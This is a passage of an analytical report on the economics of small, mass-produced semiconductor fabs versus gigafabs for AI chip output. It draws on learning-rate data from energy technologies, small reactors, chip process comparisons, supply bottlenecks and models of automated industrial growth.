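| 20% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

To break even, the small plants need a learning rate of about a third if *a* is 0.6 and about a quarter if *a* is 0.7. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, put typical learning rates between 5% and 30%, so breaking even is possible if *a* is 0.7 but unlikely if it is 0.6.

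These results assume that the small plants are identical, that one builder makes them all, and that every part of their cost falls with experience. The formula covers only construction, so it ignores wages, materials and the time until the plants open. It also assumes that *a* stays the same over a hundredfold range of sizes. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* warns that such a wide range is probably well outside the rule's limits, and that the rule makes the largest plants look too cheap.

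*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the learning rate to the average cost of all units built so far, instead of the cost of the latest one. The factor 1/(1 − b) then disappears, and the 100 small plants cost 1.4 or 0.9 times as much as the large one, instead of 2.1 or 1.3. These lower figures also apply if the company would otherwise build a long series of large plants and learn from them at the same rate.

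Looking only at the cost of the latest unit can also mislead, as an example from Pratama and colleagues shows. They compare a thousand 1 MW generators with eight 125 MW generators, assuming that doubling the number of units saves as much per kW as doubling their size. The cost starts at $100 per kW for the first small unit and reaches $6 per kW for the last unit in both cases. But the small generators cost about $10 per kW on average and the large ones about $8.50, because more of the small ones were built before the cost had fallen far.

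### What energy technologies show

The best-known argument for numbering up, from *Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues, 2013), is that learning in mass production generally saves as much capital as building larger units does. The paper's case study of American power generation found that large units save on operating costs mainly because they need fewer workers, an advantage that cheap automation could remove. Columbia Business School's *Building small* (2012), a press release on the research, cites supercomputers as a precedent, because in the mid-1990s it became cheaper to build them from mass-produced processors than from ever more powerful specialised ones.

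The labour argument gives little support to small fabs, because large fabs are already highly automated and spend far more on equipment than on operators. The capital argument could matter more, but it needs evidence that the cost of small units falls fast enough as more are built.

*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) compared published learning rates for 41 technologies, from household appliances to power stations. The average rate was 16%, and each tenfold reduction in unit size was associated with a rate 1.5 percentage points higher. Unit size explained only 22% of the variation in learning rates. If the trend were causal, making a unit a hundred times smaller would raise its learning rate from 16% to 19%. Even then, at a = 0.7, the 100 small plants would together cost nearly 40% more than the large one.

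*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compares small, cheap, repeatable units, which it calls "granular", with large, indivisible ones, which it calls "lumpy". Granular technologies took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, although unit cost explained only 22% of the variation in that time. Their costs also fell faster as cumulative production grew, even after the researchers removed savings that came from larger units. Unit size explained a third of the variation in that rate. In data on 350 electricity projects, cost overruns tended to grow with size for nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants but to shrink with size for solar and wind farms.

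Light bulbs and power stations differ in many ways besides size, so these correlations can't show what shrinking a particular plant would do. Wilson and colleagues also say that granular technologies have an advantage only where they can replace lumpy ones, and that steelmaking, for example, has no granular substitute.

Pratama and colleagues address the question more directly by estimating both effects for the same technology. A negative number in the table means costs rose.

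| Technology | Saving when the number of units doubles | Saving when unit size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 22% | Panel size held constant |
| Coal power | 14% | 14% |
| Onshore wind | 5% | 14% |
| Nuclear power after 1967 | −17% | 0% |

Wind turbines are factory-made and easy to replicate, yet they got cheaper mostly by getting bigger. At the rates in the table, replacing one large turbine with 100 small ones would double the cost. Even solar power benefited from scale, as doubling the number of panels in a solar farm cut the cost by about 21%. Estimates for learning are also less stable than those for size, because they also reflect changes in safety rules, material prices and building sites.

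### Solar farms and small reactors

Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects in 126 countries. Solar farms went over budget by 1% on average and nuclear plants by 120%. The researchers classed solar, wind, electricity transmission and pipelines as "modular natives", which builders assemble from a basic unit designed to be repeated. Modular natives went over budget by 12% on average, compared with 54% for everything else.

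The gap between solar and nuclear is large, but the wider comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The four "native" types are the four with the lowest overruns, and the researchers chose them without an independent measure of modularity. Roads are much less modular but went over budget by only 15%, one percentage point more than pipelines. An overrun also depends on how well the builder predicted the cost, so a project can finish on budget and still be expensive.

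Small modular reactors are a better test for fabs, because their developers want to build small, repeatable versions of a complex plant that companies normally build large. Ontario Power Generation (OPG) is building the first of four 300 MW reactors at Darlington in Canada. The province approved a budget of C$20.9 billion for all four, including C$7.7 billion for the first. Joule Post (2026), an energy news site, reports that the first unit's share includes C$1.6 billion of infrastructure for the whole site. Excluding that infrastructure, the budget was C$6.1 billion for the first reactor and an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 20%.

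In November 2026 OPG said the first reactor would miss its budget and its target date of October 2030. World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026) reports that OPG attributed this to unfinished engineering on a first-of-a-kind design and expects to largely complete a new estimate by mid-2027. Joule Post calculated that even on the old budget the power would cost $0.13–0.19 per kWh, about the same as power from new large reactors and roughly double the cost of new solar or wind. Learning could still make later units cheaper, but from a higher starting cost.

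China began building a large reactor and a small one at Changjiang, on the island of Hainan, in 2021. Builders poured the first concrete for the large one in March, and it was in commercial operation by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026). Construction of the small ACP100, which has about a tenth of the power, started four months later, but in October 2026 it was reportedly still in hot testing, which simulates operating temperatures and pressures. China had already built several reactors of the large type, while the ACP100 is the first of its kind. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of experience than of the effect of size, but a small fab with new tools would face the same disadvantage.

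Supporters of small reactors can fairly reply that nobody has built enough of them to learn much. Gaster (2025), in *Small Modular Reactors*, argues that small reactors have better prospects than large ones but must reach sufficient scale to compete. So someone has to buy the expensive early units. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) points out that small reactors also suit customers that can't use a gigawatt. The Minimal Fab similarly suits customers who need only a few chips.

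Solar power's success is a poor precedent for small fabs because a fab is comparable to a solar panel factory, not to a panel. Wilson and colleagues cite a finding that increases of tenfold or more in the output of panel factories explain over a third of the fall in panel costs from 2001 to 2012. AI chips are already small products made in large factories, since a gigafab makes millions of identical processors and data centres install them by the thousand.

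### Microreactors in chemistry

A chemical microreactor passes liquids through channels that are often less than a millimetre wide. Narrow channels have a lot of wall for their volume, so they shed heat quickly, and chemists can safely run reactions that might overheat or explode in a tank. To make more, the operator adds identical channels. This avoids one of the main problems of scaling up. A reaction often behaves differently in a bigger vessel, and the company has to develop it again.

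Dividing the flow evenly among the channels is difficult. A partly blocked channel gets less liquid, so the reaction in it runs for longer and may give a different product. The plant also needs pumps, controls and purification equipment, which usually cost less per tonne of product at a larger size. Chemical companies have therefore used microreactors mainly for dangerous or valuable products, and most bulk chemicals still come from large plants. *Economy of (Vertical) Scale* observes that many proposals for mass-produced plants involve commodities that companies already make at a much larger scale.

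Some of these proposals make sense because the raw material is scattered, like the natural gas that oil producers would otherwise burn off, or because the product is dangerous to transport, like chlorine. Neither reason applies to fabs. Chips are so light and valuable that shipping adds almost nothing to their cost, so a customer gains little from having a fab nearby unless it wants prototypes within days or a secure domestic supply.

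### What early output is worth

A company that builds many small units can start selling before it has finished building. Suppose a $20 billion plant takes 48 months to build. A rival spends the same amount on ten blocks, each of which takes 18 months to build, and opens them at even intervals between months 18 and 48. By the time the large plant opens, the blocks will have made as much as the large plant will make in its first 15 months.

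The blocks also tie up money for less time. If spending is even throughout construction, the average dollar is spent two years before the large plant opens but only nine months before a block does. With capital at 8% a year, financing adds 17% to the cost of the large plant and 6% to the cost of a block, so the blocks could cost 10% more to build and still match the large plant's total cost. The gap is smaller for a fab because most of the spending comes late in construction.

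Early output is worth much more if the product loses value quickly. If chips from a given process lost 30% of their value each year (an invented rate), the blocks' output would be worth about 60% more than the large plant's, because it would reach customers 15 months earlier on average. At a learning rate of 20%, ten blocks cost 1.6 times as much as one large plant if a is 0.6, and 1.3 times as much if a is 0.7. Early sales could roughly cover the extra cost in both cases, if a block really takes 18 months.

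The risk to capital depends on when the owner stops building. If demand collapses in month 24, both companies have spent half their budgets. The owner of the large plant has nothing to sell and needs another $10 billion to finish. The owner of the blocks has two in operation and could finish three more for $1.3 billion, which would give it half the planned capacity.

Tesla built its first battery Gigafactory this way. Big Think reports that the design had 21 blocks and that Tesla was making batteries and earning revenue within a year of announcing the factory. But the early products were battery packs assembled from cells made elsewhere, and cell production began only in January 2017, more than two years after Tesla chose the site. A fab could similarly start with packaging or the upper wiring layers, but it couldn't make complete wafers until it had every kind of tool.

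Separate sites let several crews work at once, so a problem with one permit or grid connection doesn't stop the whole programme. But they lose some of the savings from building multiple units. Locatelli's *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) counts putting several units on one site as one of the two main sources of those savings, along with learning. If the four reactors at Darlington were on separate sites, each site would need some of the infrastructure they now share.

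Small units are also quicker to redesign. The builder can correct a mistake in the next unit instead of being stuck with it in one large plant. But every change makes the units less alike, so the builder learns less from repetition. In a fab, changes also make the process harder to copy, which is why Intel froze its recipes during a ramp.

### How much of a fab is already repeated

A large fab is already partly a collection of repeated units. Toolmakers build its roughly 2,000 tools in series in their own factories, and those tools make up much of its cost. A gigafab's owner adds capacity largely by buying more copies of the same tools.

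This makes it hard for a small fab to get the savings from learning that the formula includes. The minimal line with one tool of each kind has a tenth of a large fab's tools but only a fortieth of its output. If the tools cost the same on average, the scale exponent is about 0.62, and forty such lines would cost four times as much as the large fab. If the cost of a line fell by 20% with every doubling of the number built, starting from the first line, the total would drop to 1.7 times the cost of the large fab. But a toolmaker that has already sold 1,000 etchers learns little from making 40 more. At the same learning rate, its costs fall by only about 1%, and the large fab's owner gets that saving too. The forty lines would still cost nearly four times as much.

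A company that designs its own tools starts a new learning curve, so its costs can fall quickly. But its first unit is the most expensive, and its tools have to match the performance of those that other companies have improved for decades.

The scale exponent of a fab, a, changes with the fab's size. A fab needs at least one tool of each kind, so cutting output below what that minimum set can produce saves almost nothing, and a is close to zero. Above about 25,000 wafer starts per month, doubling a fab's output requires roughly twice as many of every tool, so a is close to 1. Even without any learning, four fabs of 25,000 wafer starts per month would have a scanner cost per wafer only about 8% higher than one gigafab with 100,000. A mid-sized fab is therefore a much better unit to copy than a tiny line.

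According to a framework by Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, which they discussed with Volts, how fast a technology gets cheaper depends largely on how complex its design is and how much it must be customised for each customer or site. Fabs are complex, so by this measure their costs should fall slowly. One owner could reduce customisation by building identical copies, although local permits, power supplies and ground conditions would still force some changes.

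The chipmaking process is also hard to divide into modules. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use a definition in which the parts of a module depend strongly on one another but only weakly on other modules. Chipmaking tools are separate machines, but the steps they perform depend closely on one another. The smallest module for making a processor is therefore a complete production line with a working recipe.

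Making a plant smaller doesn't necessarily move more of the work into factories. Alva Energy's *Nuclear Engineering & Design publishes Alva's research on the construction economics* reports that larger reactors have a higher ratio of off-site to on-site work than small ones. The finding comes from the company's own model, but something similar is plausible for fabs, since a small fab spreads its foundations, utilities and permits over fewer factory-made tools.

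The parts of a fab still built on site are mainly the shell, the cleanroom and the utilities. Data centres have a growing supply of prefabricated versions, and SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* counts more than 80 companies in that market. Fabs need cleaner air, less vibration and many more gases and chemicals, so only some of these products would suit them.

If prefabrication halved the time that SupplyICs gives for the shell and cleanroom, it would save 10 to 15 of the 39 to 57 months between the start of construction and full output. If it also halved the $5 billion cost of the facility, which is optimistic, the $20 billion fab would be about 12% cheaper. A gigafab could use the same modules and would probably get a better price by ordering more of them.

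## How much AI chip output small fabs could add, with and without automated industry

A fab with 50,000 wafer starts per month processes about 35 million cm² of silicon a month. Matching that area would take 28.8 million half-inch wafers a month, which about 670 Minimal Fab lines could produce if each finished a wafer every minute and never lost one. At the subsidy listing's price of about $8 million per line, those lines would cost $5.3 billion, less than a fifth of IBS's figure for a 2 nm fab of the same capacity. But nobody has run a line at that speed, and the wafers would not hold AI processors.

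### Matching a large fab with half-inch wafers

At the speed of Hara's 2013 trial, making 28.8 million wafers a month would take about 8,300 lines and cost $67 billion, even for transistors made in 30 steps. If a process had 1,000 steps of one minute each, every wafer would occupy tools for 1,000 minutes, so the same output would take about 667,000 tools. At $270,000–400,000 each, the tools would cost $180–270 billion.

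The largest square that fits on a 12.5 mm wafer has an area of 12.5²/2 = 78 mm², compared with 858 mm² at the reticle limit. The rim is unusable, which reduces the maximum die size to about 64 mm². A 300 mm wafer holds about 1,020 dies of that size, while a 12.5 mm wafer holds one. Matching the large fab's die output would take about 1,180 lines at one wafer a minute, not 670.

Line width matters far more. With 350 nm lines instead of 13 nm ones, the circuits of one 8 cm² processor would fill roughly 5,600 half-inch wafers. A production line running at its 2013 speed would take seven weeks to make them. To contribute to AI, a small fab has to use smaller dies, an older process or the same wafers and scanners as large fabs.

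### Many small dies

Thirteen dies of 64 mm² have about the same total area as one large processor die. At 0.1 defects per cm², 94% of the small dies work, compared with 45% of the large ones. If links to neighbouring dies take up a 0.5 mm strip along every edge, the small die has 77% of its area left for computing and the large one 93%. The small dies still provide about 70% more working circuitry from the same silicon.

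Assembly reduces the gain a little further. If a packaging line places each die correctly 99.5% of the time, 94% of 13-die packages will work, and each failed package may also waste expensive memory. Signals between dies use more energy than signals within a die, so designers would have to keep most traffic within each die.

Splitting the processor into small dies therefore makes the small wafer's limit on die size tolerable, but it gives small fabs no advantage over large ones, which can make the same dies. It also means placing 13 dies per processor instead of one.

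### Older processes without EUV

TSMC's 12 nm process and its first 7 nm process did not use EUV. Nvidia made three successive AI chips with almost the same die area on 12 nm, 7 nm and a 4 nm-class process, so its published specifications give a rough idea of how much lower performance is on an older process.

| | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4 nm class |
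| Die area | 815 mm² | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Transistors | 21 billion | 54 billion | 80 billion |
| Power | 300 W | 400 W | 700 W |
| 16-bit calculations a second | 125 trillion | 312 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Chips to match one H100 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Power per calculation, H100 = 1 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1 |

These ratios reflect improvements in both process and design. The H100 has only 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100, so a chip designed today for 7 nm would probably beat the A100. A reasonable guess is that it would have a third to half of the H100's performance. The gap to the newest chips would be wider, since the H100 is several years old.

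Electricity costs alone would not rule this out. Matching an H100 with A100s takes about 570 W more, which costs $1,600 over four years at 8 cents per kWh. With V100s, the extra cost is $4,700. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of an AI chip in the tens of thousands of dollars. Packaging and memory are the bigger difficulty, because both are scarce and using three chips in place of one takes three packages and three sets of memory.

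China has had to rely on older processes because it cannot buy EUV scanners, but chips made this way can still run a data centre. Huawei's site at Horinger uses the company's own Ascend chips, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. The sites may differ in size as well as in chips, so the figure is a poor measure of the effect of the process alone.

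A small 7 nm line would not have to wait for EUV scanners, and its older scanners would add less to the cost of each wafer. Suppose an older scanner costs $80 million and exposes 300 wafers an hour for 80% of the month, and each wafer needs 80 exposures. The scanner could support about 2,200 wafer starts per month. At 500 wafer starts per month, it would add $2,700 to the cost of each wafer over five years, about a third of what a standard EUV scanner adds. The line would still need one of every other tool, and those tools would cost far more per wafer than the scanner.

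### Small fabs with standard wafers and EUV

A small fab can also buy 300 mm tools and license a leading-edge process. That removes the limits on die size and performance, but it can leave EUV scanners, the scarcest machines, mostly idle. A hundred lines that each start 500 wafers per month would need a hundred EUV scanners to do work that nine could do in one large fab. A hundred scanners is more than two years of ASML's sales at the 2025 rate. Unless ASML had scanners to spare, building these lines would reduce the world's output of advanced chips.

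The smallest EUV fab that keeps its scanner busy starts about 5,800 wafers per month. At 39 working dies per wafer, it could make about 226,000 large dies a month. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes leading systems with more than 100,000 chips. If each chip has one large die, the fab could supply a 100,000-chip system in about two weeks. The wasteful 500-wafer line would take a little over five months.

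### Shortages that small fabs would share

Suppose each accelerator needs l units of logic wafers, m of memory and p of packaging, and that L, M and P are available each month. The number of accelerators is

N = min(L/l, M/m, P/p)

More logic wafers raise N only while L/l is the smallest of the three. Epoch AI reported in a March 2026 *Data Insights* item that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. A small logic fab would have added almost nothing that year, and one using 7 nm would have used up the scarce packaging and memory three times as fast. TSMC's customers said in 2026 that wafers were their biggest constraint, so the limit can change within months, far less time than the years it takes to build even a small fab.

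Small fabs would also depend on the same suppliers of blank wafers, resist and high-purity gases. A sudden order for millions of half-inch wafers would be hard to fill, because they would have to be cut from the much larger discs in which silicon is usually supplied.

Power is scarce too. If a tenth of new computing capacity came from 7 nm chips that use 1.8 times as much energy per calculation as newer chips, total power demand would rise by 8%, or by 24% with 12 nm chips. Data centre owners who already struggle to get grid connections would rather use them for newer chips.

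### How fast the existing supply is growing

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that this is down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the sales figures did not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

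*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom supplied about 800,000 TPUs for Google in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. If each contained two large dies, they required about 41,000 wafers, or 13,700 a month. A line producing 500 wafers a month with the same process would add less than 4%. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the existing supply chain adds that much in two weeks.

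Shipments of these chips rose by 65% in that quarter, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A fab with an older process would miss the gain from more powerful chips. That gain may be larger than raw computing power suggests, since Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as raw computing power.

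Buyers would take the extra chips, since demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). But a production line that takes three years to open has to be 16 times as large as one opening today to provide the same share of new capacity.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

All this assumes that people do most of the engineering and physical work. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States estimates that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow 20–30% faster over the next two to three years, at 16.8–18.2% a year instead of 14%. Humanoid robots would not change the estimate much. After three years of growth at 18.2%, capacity would be only 11% greater than at 14%.

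The engineer expects AI to speed up planning, fault analysis and training, but not the physical steps. Assembling an EUV scanner takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. Engineers have to run wafers through the whole process to find out how the steps interact, and some faults appear only in volume production. Robots would add little inside the fab because machines already move and process the wafers, and people mainly maintain and repair the tools.

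These are good reasons to expect delays, but the engineer calls the 20–30% a guess, and it concerns the next few years. Even if each new scanner factory takes longer to open, robots could build many of them at once. The argument also depends heavily on ASML, and the engineer gives its output sometimes as about 65 EUV machines a quarter and sometimes as 65 a year. The annual figure is much closer to the 48 machines ASML sold in 2025.

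The engineer lists five things that would change the conclusion:

- AI simulations that predict yield accurately without test wafers.
- Growth in ASML's output from about 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years.
- Concrete that reaches full strength in hours.
- A new way of patterning that bypasses EUV and that manufacturers can scale up quickly.
- Past cases in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials in a complex industry.

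Work on small fabs could supply the new patterning method. Electron beams, atom beams and compact X-ray sources are all candidates, and each would benefit if AI made new machines quicker to design.

### Economies that double every year

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect automation to have much larger effects, because robots could build factories that build more robots. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Round-the-clock work and better management bring their estimate down to about one year. A second estimate, based on how quickly a $100,000 humanoid robot could earn back its cost, is similar once it includes the cost of building new factories.

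Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough research note, and in one place they give the first doubling time as "a few years" instead of one year. They also warn that if one kind of capital gets cheaper more slowly than the rest and has no substitute, it could hold back the whole expansion. EUV scanners are an obvious candidate for this kind of bottleneck.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate from American input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for the fastest growth rate g at which all the sectors can expand together:

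x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the output of each sector, A is the materials used up in production, D is the replacement of worn-out capital, and B is the capital each sector needs. Everything left after materials and replacements goes into new capacity. With robots and computers doing all the work and plants running day and night, the growth rate g is 0.79 a year. Allowing for construction delays and more expensive energy and minerals lowers it to 0.59, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years.

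The economy would take time to reach that pace. The second part estimates that energy production would take about four years to double the first time, because today's economy makes too few machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder adds that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, objects that the analysis shows such growth is possible but offers little evidence of how likely it is.

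Asked about semiconductors, Binder (posting as djbinder) replied that they make up a small share of the capital the economy needs and that producing more of them can compensate for long lead times. Binder admitted not having investigated the question in detail. The reply is a fair answer to whether expensive chips would slow the whole economy, but it is weaker on whether chip output could double every year, because a small share of the capital can still be irreplaceable. The tables also date from 2017, before EUV entered mass production, so they cannot show how quickly EUV suppliers could expand.

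None of these estimates models small fabs. Binder's treatment of time is still useful for judging them.

### What an earlier opening is worth

When an economy grows at rate g, money tied up for t extra years could otherwise have grown by a factor of e^(gt). A fab that opens t years sooner can therefore cost up to e^(gt) times as much for the same capacity and still be worth building. The table compares today's 8% cost of capital with Binder's growth rate of 0.59 per year.

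| Time saved | Acceptable cost today | Acceptable cost in Binder's economy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.04 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.08 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 1.17 times | 3.3 times |

Rapid growth would thus make speed the small fab's strongest advantage. If a hundred small plants opened two years earlier than one large plant, they would be a good investment in that economy even at twice the total cost, though they would be a poor one today. The advantage is smaller for fabs than the table suggests, because most of their spending comes late. Small fabs also save time mainly on constructing the building, and robots working day and night would shorten that stage for gigafabs too.

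The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses similar reasoning to argue for cheaper capital that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so durability is worth very little. Binder estimates that this and other changes to production methods would give doubling times of four to eight months. The limits on how much cheaper each kind of capital could be made are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

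About half of the gain from cheaper capital comes from buildings. A fab without workers could have a lighter shell, no offices and, with no one shedding particles, perhaps no clean hall. But tools make up most of a fab's cost, and a scanner is expensive because it must be accurate from its first day, not because it lasts for decades.

### What automation would change for small designs

Automated industry would make the largest difference to the cost of designing new tools. Toolmakers refused to pay an estimated $25–30 billion to redesign their machines for 450 mm wafers, and a company that wants a new small format faces a similar kind of cost. Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage. If wages made up half the cost of a $25 billion programme, this would reduce the total to $13.5 billion. AI engineers could also work on all the tools at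 once, although someone would still have to build and test prototypes.

Automation would also make it practical to look after huge numbers of tools. If each of the 667,000 tools in the half-inch example needed an hour of attention a week, the work would take 16,700 technicians. About 5,000 robots could do the same work by running longer shifts. At $30,000 each, they would cost $150 million, a tiny fraction of the price of the tools.

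Mass production could reduce that price too. If the Minimal Fab's suppliers have built 1,000 tools so far and costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the next 667,000 tools would cost roughly $33–49 billion in total, not far above the cost of a 2 nm fab. Cost would no longer be the main objection, but the lines would still print 350 nm features.

Fast lines would become more valuable for development if AI shortened the analysis of test wafers. If engineers spend 20 days analysing each round, a line with a 50-day cycle completes a round in 70 days and a line with a 5-day cycle takes 25, so the fast line is 2.8 times as quick. If AI cuts the analysis to two days, the rounds take 52 and 7 days, and the fast line is 7.4 times as quick.

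### What it would leave alone

Electrons would still repel one another, which would limit the current in each beam, but automated factories could compensate by building more machines. At 13 nm, a direct-write machine that takes 12 hours per wafer would have to cost about $94,000 to match an EUV scanner's cost per exposure, and a large fab would need over 16,000 of them. An economy that mass-produces robots for $30,000 might be able to build that many at that price, but the machines would also have to align each layer to within about a nanometre, and today's are off by about 10 nanometres or more.

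Better engineering can lower the density of defects, but detecting a small improvement will still take as many wafers. Large dies will still contain more defects than small ones, and a half-inch wafer will still hold one small die. A reader commenting on the third part of Binder's series argues that most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller, which would allow a miniature economy to double in about five weeks. Chipmaking would speed up less than machining because, although small chambers fill and empty faster, a film that grows by a few nanometres a minute takes just as long on a half-inch wafer as on a 300 mm one.

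### The designs compared

The times in the table are measured from a decision to build today and assume no automated industry. "Useful AI output" means computing power equal to 100,000 H100s a year, a low threshold that a 500-wafer line could meet with a leading-edge process and enough packaging and memory. Where no company has given a date, the times are estimates based on how long similar projects have taken.

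| Design | First output | Useful AI output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Fab | Within a year, for simple chips | None in prospect | Line width and wafer size |
| InchFab | 6 months for delivery, plus setting up | None in prospect | Lithography |
| Fab2 | No date | None planned | Unproven tools and slow beams |
| CubeFab | 1–2 years, for power devices | No processors | No operating plant |
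| Electron-beam line on 300 mm wafers | 1–2 years, for coarse patterns | No date | Beam current and alignment |
| Substrate's X-ray fab | 2028, by its own plan | 2030 or later | Unknown speed and yield |
| Small 7 nm fab without EUV | 2–3 years | 3–5 years | Idle tools, and more memory and packaging per calculation |
| Fab with one EUV scanner and a licensed process | 2–3 years | 4–5 years | Scanner supply and yield |
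| Newcomer's mid-sized fab, like Rapidus | About 2 years | 5 years or more | Yield |
| Gigafab built by an experienced chipmaker | 2–3 years | 3–4 years | Scanners, packaging and memory |
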